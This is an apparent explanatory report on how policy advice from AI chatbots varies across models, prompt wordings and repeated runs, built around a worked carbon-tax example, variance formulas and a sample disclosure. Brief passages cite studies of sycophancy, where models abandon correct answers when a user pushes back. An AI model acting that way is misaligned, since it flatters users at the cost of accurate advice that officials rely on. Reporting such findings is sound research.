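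The missing label also makes the models look more alike. Two models that favour a proposition will nearly always give the same answer, while two economists who favour it may differ in how strongly they agree. In a rough calculation that assumes everyone answered at random in the proportions in the table, two economists would match 28% of the time and two models 44%. If the models had divided their favourable answers between "agree" and "strongly agree" as the economists did, their figure would fall to 29%. The missing label could therefore account for as much as half of the 30-point gap between model pairs and expert pairs. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the correlation between answers, which depends less on exact labels, was also much higher for models (0.65) than for economists (0.37).

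Gürdal and Torul also counted answers one step apart as near matches. By that measure, the models matched the panel on 78.0% to 96.6% of propositions. But "agree" and "uncertain" are also one step apart, and a government might adopt a plan after the first answer and postpone it after the second. For policy advice, a better measure would merge the two degrees of agreement and keep "uncertain" separate.

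Training that pushes models towards neutral language may explain why "strongly agree" is missing from their answers. To infer answers from the models' explanations instead, Gürdal and Torul compared each explanation with five sample justifications, one for each possible answer. On average, this method gave "strongly agree" a 22.3% share. This is weak evidence that the models hold stronger views than they state, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the sample justifications, and the inferred answers matched the panel much less often than the stated answers did.

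### Where the models and economists parted

The widest gap by topic was in health, education and welfare, where models answered "agree" 72.4% of the time and economists 40.4%. The missing label inflates this gap as well. If economists chose "strongly agree" and gave no opinion as often on this topic as on the others, about 65% of those with a view were in favour. The difference is harder to explain this way in macroeconomics and international economics, where models chose "disagree" about 28% of the time, roughly double the economists' rate.

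The models also differed widely in how often they were uncertain or disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave uncertain answers to 32.9% of propositions and Grok 4.1 to 0.7%. Grok 4.1 disagreed with 43.7% of propositions and GPT-5.2 with 15.5%. Particular pairs of models can therefore differ greatly even when the average rate of agreement between models is high.

Models departed further from the panel's most common answer when the economists were divided. Match rates were lower on propositions published after 2019, but once Gürdal and Torul controlled for expert disagreement and uncertainty, the trend over time shrank by 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that models fail on contested questions rather than recent ones. "Fail" may be too strong, because the most common answer to a contested question may have the support of only 40% of the panel, and a model that gives the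 answer favored by another large group of economists has not necessarily made a mistake.

The models' stated confidence is of little use for identifying answers that differ from the panel's. It averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Each model's average confidence was at most 0.57 points lower when its answers differed from the panel's than when they matched.

### Similar priorities, different decisions

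Models can also weigh the same considerations and still recommend different things. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to score economic plans from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each prompt forecast a plan's effect on growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, pollution and bank stability. Each of these seven forecasts had a higher and a lower version, giving 128 combinations. Chupilkin ran every combination 100 times at temperature 1, using GPT-4o mini for five kinds of policy and four other models for a fiscal stimulus.

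This design, called a conjoint experiment, varies the forecasts independently to show how much each one changes the score. In all five models, high unemployment lowered the score for the stimulus more than any other forecast. Inequality, pollution, bank stability and debt generally came next, and inflation and growth mattered least. Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent" and describes the models' priorities as left of centre.

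The scores themselves were much less consistent.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Effect of high unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 64.3 | 70 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.1 | 65 | −17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 60 | −36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.6 | 45 | −22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 48.6 | 25 | −41.7 |

If a finance minister adopted any package that scored above 50, Claude Haiku 3.5, with a median score of 70, would have recommended adoption at least half of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from the same company, would have recommended rejection at least half of the time based on the same forecasts. The two models shared a main concern but differed in how much weight they gave it and in how readily they approved any package.

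The importance of growth relative to other priorities differs between versions of Chupilkin's paper. In the July 2025 version, growth was the least important factor in most scenarios. In the revised version of December 2025, Chupilkin reports a strong preference for high growth, alongside low unemployment and low inequality. A factor's weight in a conjoint experiment depends on how far apart its values in the prompt are. Growth may have seemed to matter so little in the first version because both forecasts were increases, one of 2 percentage points and one of 0.5, so even the worse one was a small improvement.

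### Survey questions, bills and court cases

Results on political questions can depend heavily on the type of question. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models on three kinds of US material: 46 policy questions from a large election survey, 1,221 bills and resolutions voted on in Congress, and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The prompts told the models to act as a voter for the survey questions, a House member for the bills and resolutions, and a judge for the court cases.

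On the survey, all 41 models compared with 2022 voters fell on the Democratic side of the scale, and some were more liberal than the average self-identified strong Democrat. On the bills, the models' positions covered nearly the whole distance between the two parties. On the court cases, most models agreed with Democratic-appointed and Republican-appointed justices at similar rates.

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how consistent each model was. They coded conservative survey answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1, then calculated the variance, which is 0 when all answers fall on one side and 1 when they divide evenly. The models averaged 0.60, about the same as strong partisans (0.61) and lower than the median voter (0.79). For bills and court cases, the researchers coded whether a model voted with most Republicans or most Democrats. The median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for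 cases.

The paper describes the votes on both bills and cases as split almost evenly between the parties. Its figures support this for cases, where a variance of 0.99 corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. For bills, a variance of 0.66 corresponds to about 79 to 21, only slightly more even than the survey answers' split of about 82 to 18. The models were still far less consistent than members of Congress, who had a median variance of 0.19 when measured against their own party.

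The difference is probably mainly because the liberal and conservative answers are easier to identify in the survey questions. They are obvious in a question about banning abortion or raising spending on welfare, but often not in the description of a bill, and a court case about a filing deadline may have no liberal side. Many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so. The three roles could also have contributed, although removing the role from the survey prompt left most of the answers unchanged.

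Models sometimes take similar positions when voting on legislative text. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, gave models thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, removing the preambles and keeping only the clauses that state what the motion would do. The models, mostly small and now old, clustered around centre-left economic positions in the Netherlands and Norway and slightly further to the right in Spain. A clause that plainly states the proposed action may resemble a survey question more than the title of an American bill does.

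A habit of voting yes can also hide a model's politics. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two large open-weight models without an assigned persona each voted for 43 of 47 proposals. Any two models that do this must cast the same vote at least 83% of the time, whatever their politics. They will also seem to support whichever side, left or right, wrote the proposal. In moral dilemmas, models tended to prefer "no", so researchers cannot apply the same correction to every kind of question.

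Open questions also let a model avoid taking a side. Aldahoul and colleagues put real users' political questions to five newer models, then had three other models classify those replies and the ones the users had originally received from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Depending on the model, 64% to 81% of replies were neutral. The liberal share exceeded the conservative share by 6 percentage points for the original replies and by 24 for Mistral Large 3. The three classifiers' labels agreed only modestly, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a survey that allows only "support" or "oppose" clearly produces more partisan answers than most users would see.

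### One reading from each model

Officials also use models to find out what a law or proposal contains. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They chose 91 exemplary policies, mostly American, on the governance of AI and related markets, and defined 31 criteria under five aims: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety. Six commercial models received the same prompt and scored documents from 0 to 100 on each criterion.

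The models usually agreed on a document's main aim but not on its secondary ones. For the AI provisions of a US defence authorisation act, GPT-5.2 scored safety at 46, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored it at about 44. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave antitrust and civil rights zero. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave antitrust the maximum of 100 and industrial policy almost nothing.

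Carvão and colleagues compared these scores with those of their own system, which measures how similar a document's language is to the criteria. Their system spreads its scores much more evenly, and they argue that the commercial models miss secondary aims. But their system can score irrelevant criteria too highly. It gave the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, 41.2 for antitrust and 40.7 for national security, so a commercial model's zero may sometimes be more accurate.

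The researchers then sorted 883 more documents by main aim. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the researchers' system produced broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. Their classifications differed mostly on whether a document was about safety or national security, which overlap when the subject is cybersecurity.

In a later article about the study, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), Carvão and colleagues report that Grok put more than 70% of its total score on a single aim for nearly two-thirds of documents. They caution that the study does not establish whether such differences come from training, product design or "ordinary run-to-run variation", and think all three probably contribute. They also argue that the pattern is systematic, because it held across both sets of documents.

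That argument is reasonable for a model's overall tendency, since random differences should largely cancel out over hundreds of documents. It does not rule out prompt sensitivity, because every document came with the same prompt structure. It also does not help an official who has one document and two conflicting readings of it.

If two models each label a borderline document "national security" in 60% of runs and "safety" in the other 40%, one run from each will conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), although the models behave identically. An official might attribute the conflict to the choice of supplier, but two runs of the first model would conflict just as often. If the first model instead chooses "national security" in 80% of runs and the second in 40%, runs from different models will conflict 56% of the time, compared with 32% for two runs of the first model and 48% for two runs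 of the second. Those two same-model rates average 40%, so only the remaining 16 percentage points come from the difference between the models, and calculating that figure requires repeated runs of each model.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this problem. If one model gives an answer a 55% probability and another gives it 45%, they will normally disagree every time at temperature zero even though they are almost alike, while models with probabilities of 95% and 55% will normally agree every time. The economists' panel study has this limitation, so its 69.4% could be higher or lower than the agreement between chatbots at their usual settings.

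Chupilkin ran each prompt 100 times, which allows a firmer conclusion. The seven forecasts explained between 69% and 85% of the variance in each model's scores for the stimulus, so sampling can account for at most the remaining 15% to 31%. Each model's average comes from 12,800 answers, so the gap between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### What agreement between models can show

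If several models repeatedly give the same answer, that answer probably does not depend on one company's product or on an unrepresentative sample. This matters to a ministry that may change suppliers. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the models learn from overlapping text and then go through similar further training. Models that analyse data can also default to the same method, as they did with trends in financial markets.

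Aldahoul and colleagues found direct evidence that later training makes models more alike. They compared three models from different developers before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a program that continues text into a chatbot. Before tuning, two of the models were close to the political centre on the 2022 survey and the third was moderately liberal. Afterwards, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. An official consulting the three chatbots would have received similar answers, partly because their developers trained them in similar ways.

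Models may also agree because they memorized the economists' published answers. Gürdal and Torul found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's average distance from the panel rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale for propositions published just after its training data ended, while Claude 3 Haiku showed no detectable change. Memorization probably explains only a little of the agreement between models, which fell from 72% on propositions from 2011–2018 to 66% on those from 2024–2026.

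It is harder to establish which way the models' shared views lean. Ten of the 15 models matched economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, which Gürdal and Torul class as market-oriented, slightly more often than they matched those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But when Gürdal and Torul compared the models' explanations with simulated arguments by well-known economists, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Daron Acemoglu of MIT than to John Cochrane of Hoover on the propositions that divided the two. The second test is weaker because Claude wrote the simulated arguments.

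Questions with verified answers are a better test of shared error. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) asked 20 models whether one economic factor raises or lowers another, in cases where supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect opposite results. Eighteen were more accurate when the verified result was the one intervention supporters would expect. When it was the one free-market supporters would expect, a second model would often be a poor check on the first.

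If five models each had a 20% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong about once in 3,000 questions. If they all made the same errors, all five would be wrong once in five questions. Real models lie somewhere between these two cases, and we can't tell where from their rate of agreement alone.

Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement. When two models give opposite answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, and an official knows to look at the evidence. Even agreement settles little on a question of values. All five models in Chupilkin's experiment gave more weight to unemployment than to inflation, but a finance minister cannot learn from this which of the two the country's voters would rather avoid.

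## Measuring the spread of one recommendation

When two models give conflicting advice, an official needs repeated runs of each to work out how much of the conflict comes from the models. The many-analysts design offers a way to organise those runs. With models in place of human analysts, it becomes a procedure for a single policy question:

1. Fix the question and the options.
2. Write several prompts with the same meaning.
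3. Choose the models.
4. Run every model with every prompt, at least twice.
5. Exclude invalid answers by a rule set beforehand.
6. Code each remaining answer as a number or as one of the options.
7. Report every run.

Suppose a finance ministry uses this procedure to decide on a carbon tax, which charges companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The tax is expensive to set up, so the ministry will introduce it only if the recommended rate is at least $50 a tonne.

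### Prompts and models

The question has to specify which number the model should give. If one run gives a rate for the first year and another gives a rate for 2040, part of the spread will come from the difference in years. The ministry should therefore ask for the first-year rate and put the same facts about the economy in every prompt.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using models to grade language learners' writing, Kishore (2026) warns that prompt wordings that change the task make the answers look too variable, while nearly identical wordings hide real variation. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before anyone runs them. Zhang and colleagues similarly had two people review every scenario for their 240 decisions, and any that failed were revised and reviewed again.

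Researchers disagree about which features can differ between prompts that count as equivalent. Kishore would vary the role given to the model and the format of the answer, while *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* keeps the format fixed. Fixing both is safer for policy advice. A role such as "environmental economist" can imply certain values, and models in the military simulations behaved differently when they ranked options instead of writing freely.

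Aczel and colleagues recommend that organisers of many-analysts studies set eligibility criteria and a minimum number of analysts before recruiting anyone. For the ministry, this means listing the models and the number of runs before it sees any answers. Otherwise, it could keep adding models until the average rose above $50.

### Screening and coding the answers

A good exclusion rule depends on an answer's form, not its recommendation. Zhang and colleagues accepted an answer only if it chose "yes", "no" or "uncertain", gave its ratings as whole numbers from 1 to 5 and included an explanation. They expected 20,160 answers, failed to obtain 49 after repeated attempts and rejected another 32. The ministry could similarly exclude answers that contain no figure. If it dropped answers under $20 as unrealistic after seeing them, it would raise the average. It should also count refusals separately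 for each model, because a model that refuses some wordings may answer differently from the other models when it does reply.

Invalid answers can be perfectly repeatable. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) had three models select genes from a table of statistical results, with ten runs of each prompt. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Comparing the answers with the table revealed the error. A ministry that gives a model a fixed list of options can likewise check the model's answers against the list.

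The coding rule also has to cover awkward answers, such as "$40 to $60". The ministry could record the midpoint or treat the answer as invalid, as long as it decides in advance. If a model does the coding, its mistakes will look like variation in the advice. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models code conversations. One model, playing a user, discussed contested topics with a chatbot, and another judged whether the chatbot ended up agreeing, disagreeing or staying neutral. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, it gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations. Different judge models agreed with one another on 78% to 90% of conversations.

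When the answers are data analyses, the coder should read the computer code as well as the written report. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decisions" for choices that appear in the code but not in the report. A coder who read only the report would miss these choices and might conclude that two different analyses had used the same method.

### Splitting the variance

Once the ministry has a number from every valid run, it can treat each one as a sum:

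answer = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt effect + run-to-run residual

Suppose the overall mean is $60. One model tends to recommend $10 more than average, and one wording tends to lower the answers by $6. That wording affects this model less than the others, which adds back $5. This run comes out $3 below the average for that model and wording. The answer is then 60 + 10 − 6 + 5 − 3, or $66.

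The size of each effect across many answers is its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the effects are independent, their variances add up, though their standard deviations do not. Suppose the ministry finds these values:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 | $10.0 |
| Prompt | 36 | $6.0 |
| Model-by-prompt | 28 | $5.3 |
| Run-to-run residual | 36 | $6.0 |
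| Total | 200 | $14.1 |

The threshold of $50 is $10, or 0.71 standard deviations, below the mean. If the answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 24% of them fall below the threshold. So if officials each asked one model once, about one in four would get advice that led the ministry to drop the tax, even though the average answer supports it.

Averaging several answers reduces each variance only by the number of times that its source varies. With *m* models, *p* prompts and *r* runs of each combination, the variance of the average is:

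100/*m* + 36/*p* + 28/(*mp*) + 36/(*mpr*)

Repeating one prompt on one model reduces only the last term. Ten repeats give a variance of 100 + 36 + 28 + 3.6 = 167.6, so the standard deviation falls only from 14.1 to 12.9. Unlimited repeats would leave it at 12.8. Running the same five prompts once on each of four models gives a variance of 25 + 7.2 + 1.4 + 1.8 = 35.4, a standard deviation of about 5.9.

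| Models | Prompts | Runs of each combination | Total answers | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the average is below $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $14.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | $12.9 | 22% |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | $10.2 | 16% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | $8.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | $5.9 | 5% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 | $5.9 | 4% |

Running each combination twice hardly improves the average, but it lets the ministry separate the model-by-prompt effect from the run-to-run residual. With only one run of each, an unusual answer could come from either.

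To estimate the variances, the ministry can start with pairs of runs from the same combination, which differ only because of the residual. With five prompts and two runs of each, the expected variance between the models' averages is 100 + 28/5 + 36/10 = 109.2, so the ministry has to subtract 9.2 to get the variance of the model effect. Standard statistical software estimates all four variances together.

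Averaging more answers makes the mean more certain, but about 24% of single answers will still be below $50. The ministry should also count that share directly, because real answers may not follow a bell curve. Models may give round numbers more often, and AI analyses of the football data formed two separate clusters. If many answers are exactly $50, the result also depends on whether the threshold is "at least $50" or "more than $50".

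### Are the models and prompts random draws?

The formula assumes that the four models and five prompts are random draws from a wider population. This assumption is doubtful, especially for models. A ministry chooses products it knows and can buy, and the few leading developers train their models on overlapping text. The population also changes whenever a company releases a new version. Prompts are easier to sample, but five wordings by one official are probably more alike than wordings by five officials who had never discussed the question. The measured spread is therefore likely to be too narrow across both models and prompts.

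*Hidden Measurement Error* does not treat models as random draws, because researchers usually choose them deliberately. Kishore accepts either approach, depending on the claim. If the ministry wants to know only what its own four models recommend on average, differences between them do not add error to the average. The remaining variance is 7.2 + 1.4 + 1.8 = 10.4, which gives a standard deviation of $3.2 instead of $5.9. The ministry can report the smaller figure for those four models, but not as a guide to what a fifth would recommend.

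*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and its accuracy on all questions of that kind, which has a wider margin of error. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across all such questions.

Four models are also too few to measure the model variance well. Even if the ministry knew each model's average exactly, a variance estimate of 100 from four randomly drawn models would have a 95% confidence interval from about 32 to 1,390. That corresponds to a standard deviation between models of about $6 to $37. A careful report would therefore state that the $5.9 for the average is also uncertain.

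No formula for spread can detect an error that all the models share. Kishore simulated such an error by making every model score longer texts higher. The combined scores still agreed well with human raters' scores and passed the usual tests. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked directly whether the gap between model and human scores grew with text length. For the carbon tax, the ministry could check whether the answers all rely on the same outdated estimate of climate damage.

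### What studies have found

Several studies have split variation in this way, and their results depend heavily on the task. Haase and colleagues used the same five-part equation for their creative task. The model-by-prompt effect accounted for 12% of the variance in originality, slightly more than sampling did, so some prompts worked much better with some models than with others. The prompt share was 36%, but this is a poor measure of the effect of rewording alone, because five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as giving an example or assigning a creative persona. A ministry would not count those prompts as the same question.

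In *Hidden Measurement Error*, models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, most of the variance came instead from differences between the questions.

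A ministry asking about a carbon tax cannot apply such percentages directly, because it is asking one question and these studies average over many. Two models can have the same average across 100 questions and still disagree about one of them. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities. Differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation on average, and for 13% in scores for integrity. The rest arose because some models gave higher scores overall than others and because the models ranked the texts differently. On a single question, both would appear as a model effect.

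Nogueira and colleagues had models play the user in chatbot conversations about 38 topics, including a wealth tax and pension reform in Brazil. They ran 148 conversations twice with the same model as the user, and the verdict on the chatbot's final position matched in 79.1% of cases. In a separate set of conversations, eight different models played the user, and any two of them led to the same verdict about 73% of the time. Changing the model that played the user therefore added only about six percentage points to the 21% disagreement between repeats.

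The researchers changed the model that played the user, which mostly changes the prompts the advising chatbot receives. These figures therefore do not measure how much advice depends on the adviser's model. Even the same user model wrote new arguments each time, so the 21% includes some prompt sensitivity as well as sampling variation. The six-point difference is also imprecise, because the 79.1% comes from 148 pairs and has a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

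### How many runs a yes-or-no question needs

For yes-or-no advice, the main result is the share of runs that support the plan. Its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of independent runs. If 14 of 20 runs support a carbon tax, the share is 70% and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's long-run support could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and 20 runs are barely enough to distinguish 70% support from an even split.

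The ministry can also rearrange the formula to find how many runs it needs. For a 95% margin of 10 points around a share of 70%, it needs 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3/0.1², or about 81 runs. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 323. If the ministry cannot estimate the share in advance, it should plan for 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. A 10-point margin then takes about 96 runs.

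The standard error formula fails when every run agrees, because it gives zero. After 20 identical answers, the model could still give a different one up to about 14% of the time.

All these numbers are valid only if the runs are independent. That is a reasonable assumption for repeats of one prompt on one model, but the result then applies only to that prompt and model. Suppose the ministry wants to know about models in general, and the 20 runs come from four models, with five runs each. Answers from the same model tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, the 20 runs carry as much information as about seven independent ones, and the standard error rises from 10 points to 18. Adding models would then reduce the error more than adding runs of the same four models.

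### From the spread to the decision

If an answer of at least $50 counts as "introduce the tax" and a lower answer counts as "do not", the flip rate for the carbon tax is 24%. With the same spread, the flip rate would be about 2% if the mean were $80 and about 44% if it were $52.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) shows that a low flip rate can hide a large change in probability. Models chose between two people in need of medical care, and the study measured how new facts changed the probability of each choice. The largest shift in the study occurred when DeepSeek V4 Flash was given a fact about caregiving, but the model's choice changed in only 19% of cases. The probability had often started so far below 50% that even a large shift did not bring it to that level. Reporting the average change as well as the flip rate avoids mistaking such a model for a stable one.

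Conversely, small changes can flip an answer that is already close to the threshold. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how 11 models responded when a user challenged their answers, and found that the effects on flips were several times larger for questions near a model's tipping point. They also point out that a flip rate counts corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers alike.

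Governments already measure distance from a threshold when they appraise spending. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's guidance, requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option, meaning the value a key assumption would have to reach for the option to stop being worthwhile. For the ministry's rule, the switching value is $50, so the average recommendation would have to fall by $10, or 17%, to change the decision. Officials can compare that $10 with the standard deviation, which is $14.1 for a single answer and $5.9 for the 20-answer average.

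The more a wrong decision would cost, the more checking is worthwhile. Suppose the average over all suitable models and prompts would lead to the right decision, and the wrong one would cost the country $100 million. A single answer with a 24% chance of leading to the wrong decision then has an expected cost of $24 million, compared with about $5 million for the average of four models and five prompts. Twenty answers would cost about $34 even if each were a full data analysis like those Miao and colleagues ran on immigration, which cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes each. However, if the models share an error, the average may also be wrong, and the ministry would gain more by spending its time on outside evidence.

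Some flips do little harm. Gemini's voting advice differed from a conventional formula's for about 30% of the Germans in the study by Atkinson and Saproza, but just over 10% of cases carried a risk that the recommended party would match the voter's views less well than the party they had chosen themselves. In the carbon tax case, answers of $49 and $51 lead to opposite decisions under the ministry's rule, even though the two rates would have nearly the same effects. If many answers are that close to the threshold, the ministry should question whether such a sharp cut-off makes sense. *The Green Book 2026* similarly tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a set value.

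The two possible mistakes may also have different costs. Suppose introducing a harmful tax would cost $300 million and failing to introduce a beneficial one would cost $100 million. The ministry should then introduce the tax only if the probability that it is beneficial exceeds 300/(300 + 100), or 75%. Although 76% of the answers are at or above $50 and so favour the tax, that share is not the probability that the tax is beneficial. To estimate the probability from the share, the ministry would need a record of how often such advice had proved correct.

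### A model disclosure

A short disclosure can give a minister the main results, with every prompt and answer in an annex. The annex should also record the exact model versions, dates and settings, so that an auditor can repeat the work. Publishing every run shows whether a quoted answer is typical, much as the m-value does for a data analysis. For the carbon tax, the disclosure might read:

- We asked what carbon tax, in dollars a tonne, the country should charge in its first year. The ministry will introduce the tax if the answer is $50 or more.
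- We ran four models twice with each of five equivalent prompts, which gave 40 answers. We excluded one that contained no figure, under a rule set beforehand.
- The average was $60, and the answers ranged from $31 to $91. Nine of the 39 valid answers (23%) were below $50.
- The four models' averages were $48, $56, $64 and $72, so the decision could depend on which model we used. Averages for the five prompts ranged from $52 to $68.
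- These figures show how much the answers varied, not whether $60 is the right rate. Other models might give different answers, and all four could share the same error.

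## Whether ensembles or reported spreads should be required

The finance ministry in the carbon tax example chose to publish its spread. A government could make that compulsory. It could also require advisers to combine several answers into one, or to disclose the prompts and model versions they used. Combining answers makes advice steadier but can conceal how far the answers differed, while disclosure lets other people check the advice without making it steadier.

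### Who would have to do what

When officials use a chatbot, a vendor usually supplies the model, an agency buys it, and an adviser writes the prompts and passes on the results. A requirement to run ensembles or to report spreads would give each of them different work.

| Duty | Adviser | Agency | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine answers | Runs the question several times and passes on the average or majority answer | Pays for models from more than one company | Could build repeated runs into the product |
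| Report the spread | States how far the answers differed and whether the decision depends on it | Sets the number of runs and the form of the report | Offers a way to repeat a prompt in bulk |
| Disclose prompts and versions | Keeps every prompt and answer | Stores the records and decides what to publish | Identifies the exact model and announces changes to it |

The adviser has to do most of the combining and reporting, because a vendor doesn't know which wordings of a policy question are equivalent or what threshold the decision depends on. But only the vendor knows when it has changed the model behind a product name. A vendor could also build an ensemble into its chatbot by running each question five times and displaying only the majority answer. Users would then see the answer change less often, but they would also be less likely to find out that the model's answers varied.

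The duty also needs a boundary, since reporting a spread for every email written with a chatbot would be excessive. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of AlgorithmWatch guidelines by Helming and Marsh, suggests applying its checks whenever a chatbot's output could affect a policy's goal, whose interests count most, the options under discussion or the justification for a recommendation. This would cover a lot of everyday work, often including requests for background on an unfamiliar subject, though it would usually exclude copying figures from documents into a table.

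### What averaging removes

Combining answers improves them only as far as their errors cancel. Suppose an adviser collects *n* answers to a question with a numerical answer. The error in each is its distance from the right answer, the errors all have variance *s*², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

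[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Averaging more answers shrinks the second term but not the first. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten answers leaves 55% of the variance of a single answer, and adding more answers can't reduce it below half. The table shows the share that remains at other correlations.

| Correlation between errors | 3 answers | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
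|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

The ministry's earlier calculation measured how far its average might be from the average of all suitable models. Here the error is the distance from the right answer, so it includes any error that all the models share.

The spread of the answers does not reveal this shared part, because it moves every answer in the same direction. On average, the variance among the answers is only *s*²(1 − *r*). Suppose several carbon tax recommendations have a standard deviation of $10 around their own average. If the errors are independent, each answer's error also has a standard deviation of $10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation is about $22, so the reported spread would be less than half of the real uncertainty.

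### How far models share errors

Forecasting questions are useful for measuring shared errors because the right answer eventually becomes known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast and found that the errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models' forecasts leaves about 85% of a single model's error variance.

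The error correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models made the same mistakes. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on the outcome, even though 50% might be the best possible forecast. The correlation therefore reflects both the models' shared mistakes and outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Averaging the forecasts removes neither source of error, so 0.77 is still the right figure to use in the formula.

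The models also shared a bias, which averaging cannot remove. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so the mean of their forecasts would have been about 11 points too high.

The three models that Spiro tested had Brier scores of 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Given the correlations and biases that Spiro reports, an ensemble that averaged the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150. That is better than the best single model, but worse than the combined forecast of Metaculus's human users, which scored 0.084. The models' scores may also overstate their forecasting ability, because they could have learned some of the outcomes in training. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely, the average correlation between the models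 was 0.78.

These are old models, and newer ones should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that models would not count as similar just because both were often right. This overlap was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. An agency that builds an ensemble should therefore include models from several developers, but picking the most accurate model from each may make the errors more correlated again.

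Averaging works better when the models' errors are unrelated. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, scores from any two models for the same company texts correlated at only 0.52 on average, but averaging across providers still ranked the texts reliably on most of the qualities measured. At that correlation, the averages of two separate seven-model panels would correlate at about 0.88. But two panels can also agree because they share an error, so the study recommends checking the scores against human coding or some other external standard.

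### Equally accurate models with different errors

An agency that tries to avoid all this by choosing one model with a high test score takes a risk, because models with similar scores can give different answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on two demanding multiple-choice tests, one with 12,032 questions across 14 disciplines and one with 448 expert-level science questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. The prompts were fixed and the models always took their most probable answer, so sampling does not explain the differences.

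Two models can disagree often and still share errors. If each answered 70% of the questions correctly and their errors were independent, they would disagree on at least 42% of the questions. If they disagreed on only 30%, they would be far from interchangeable but would still tend to fail on the same questions.

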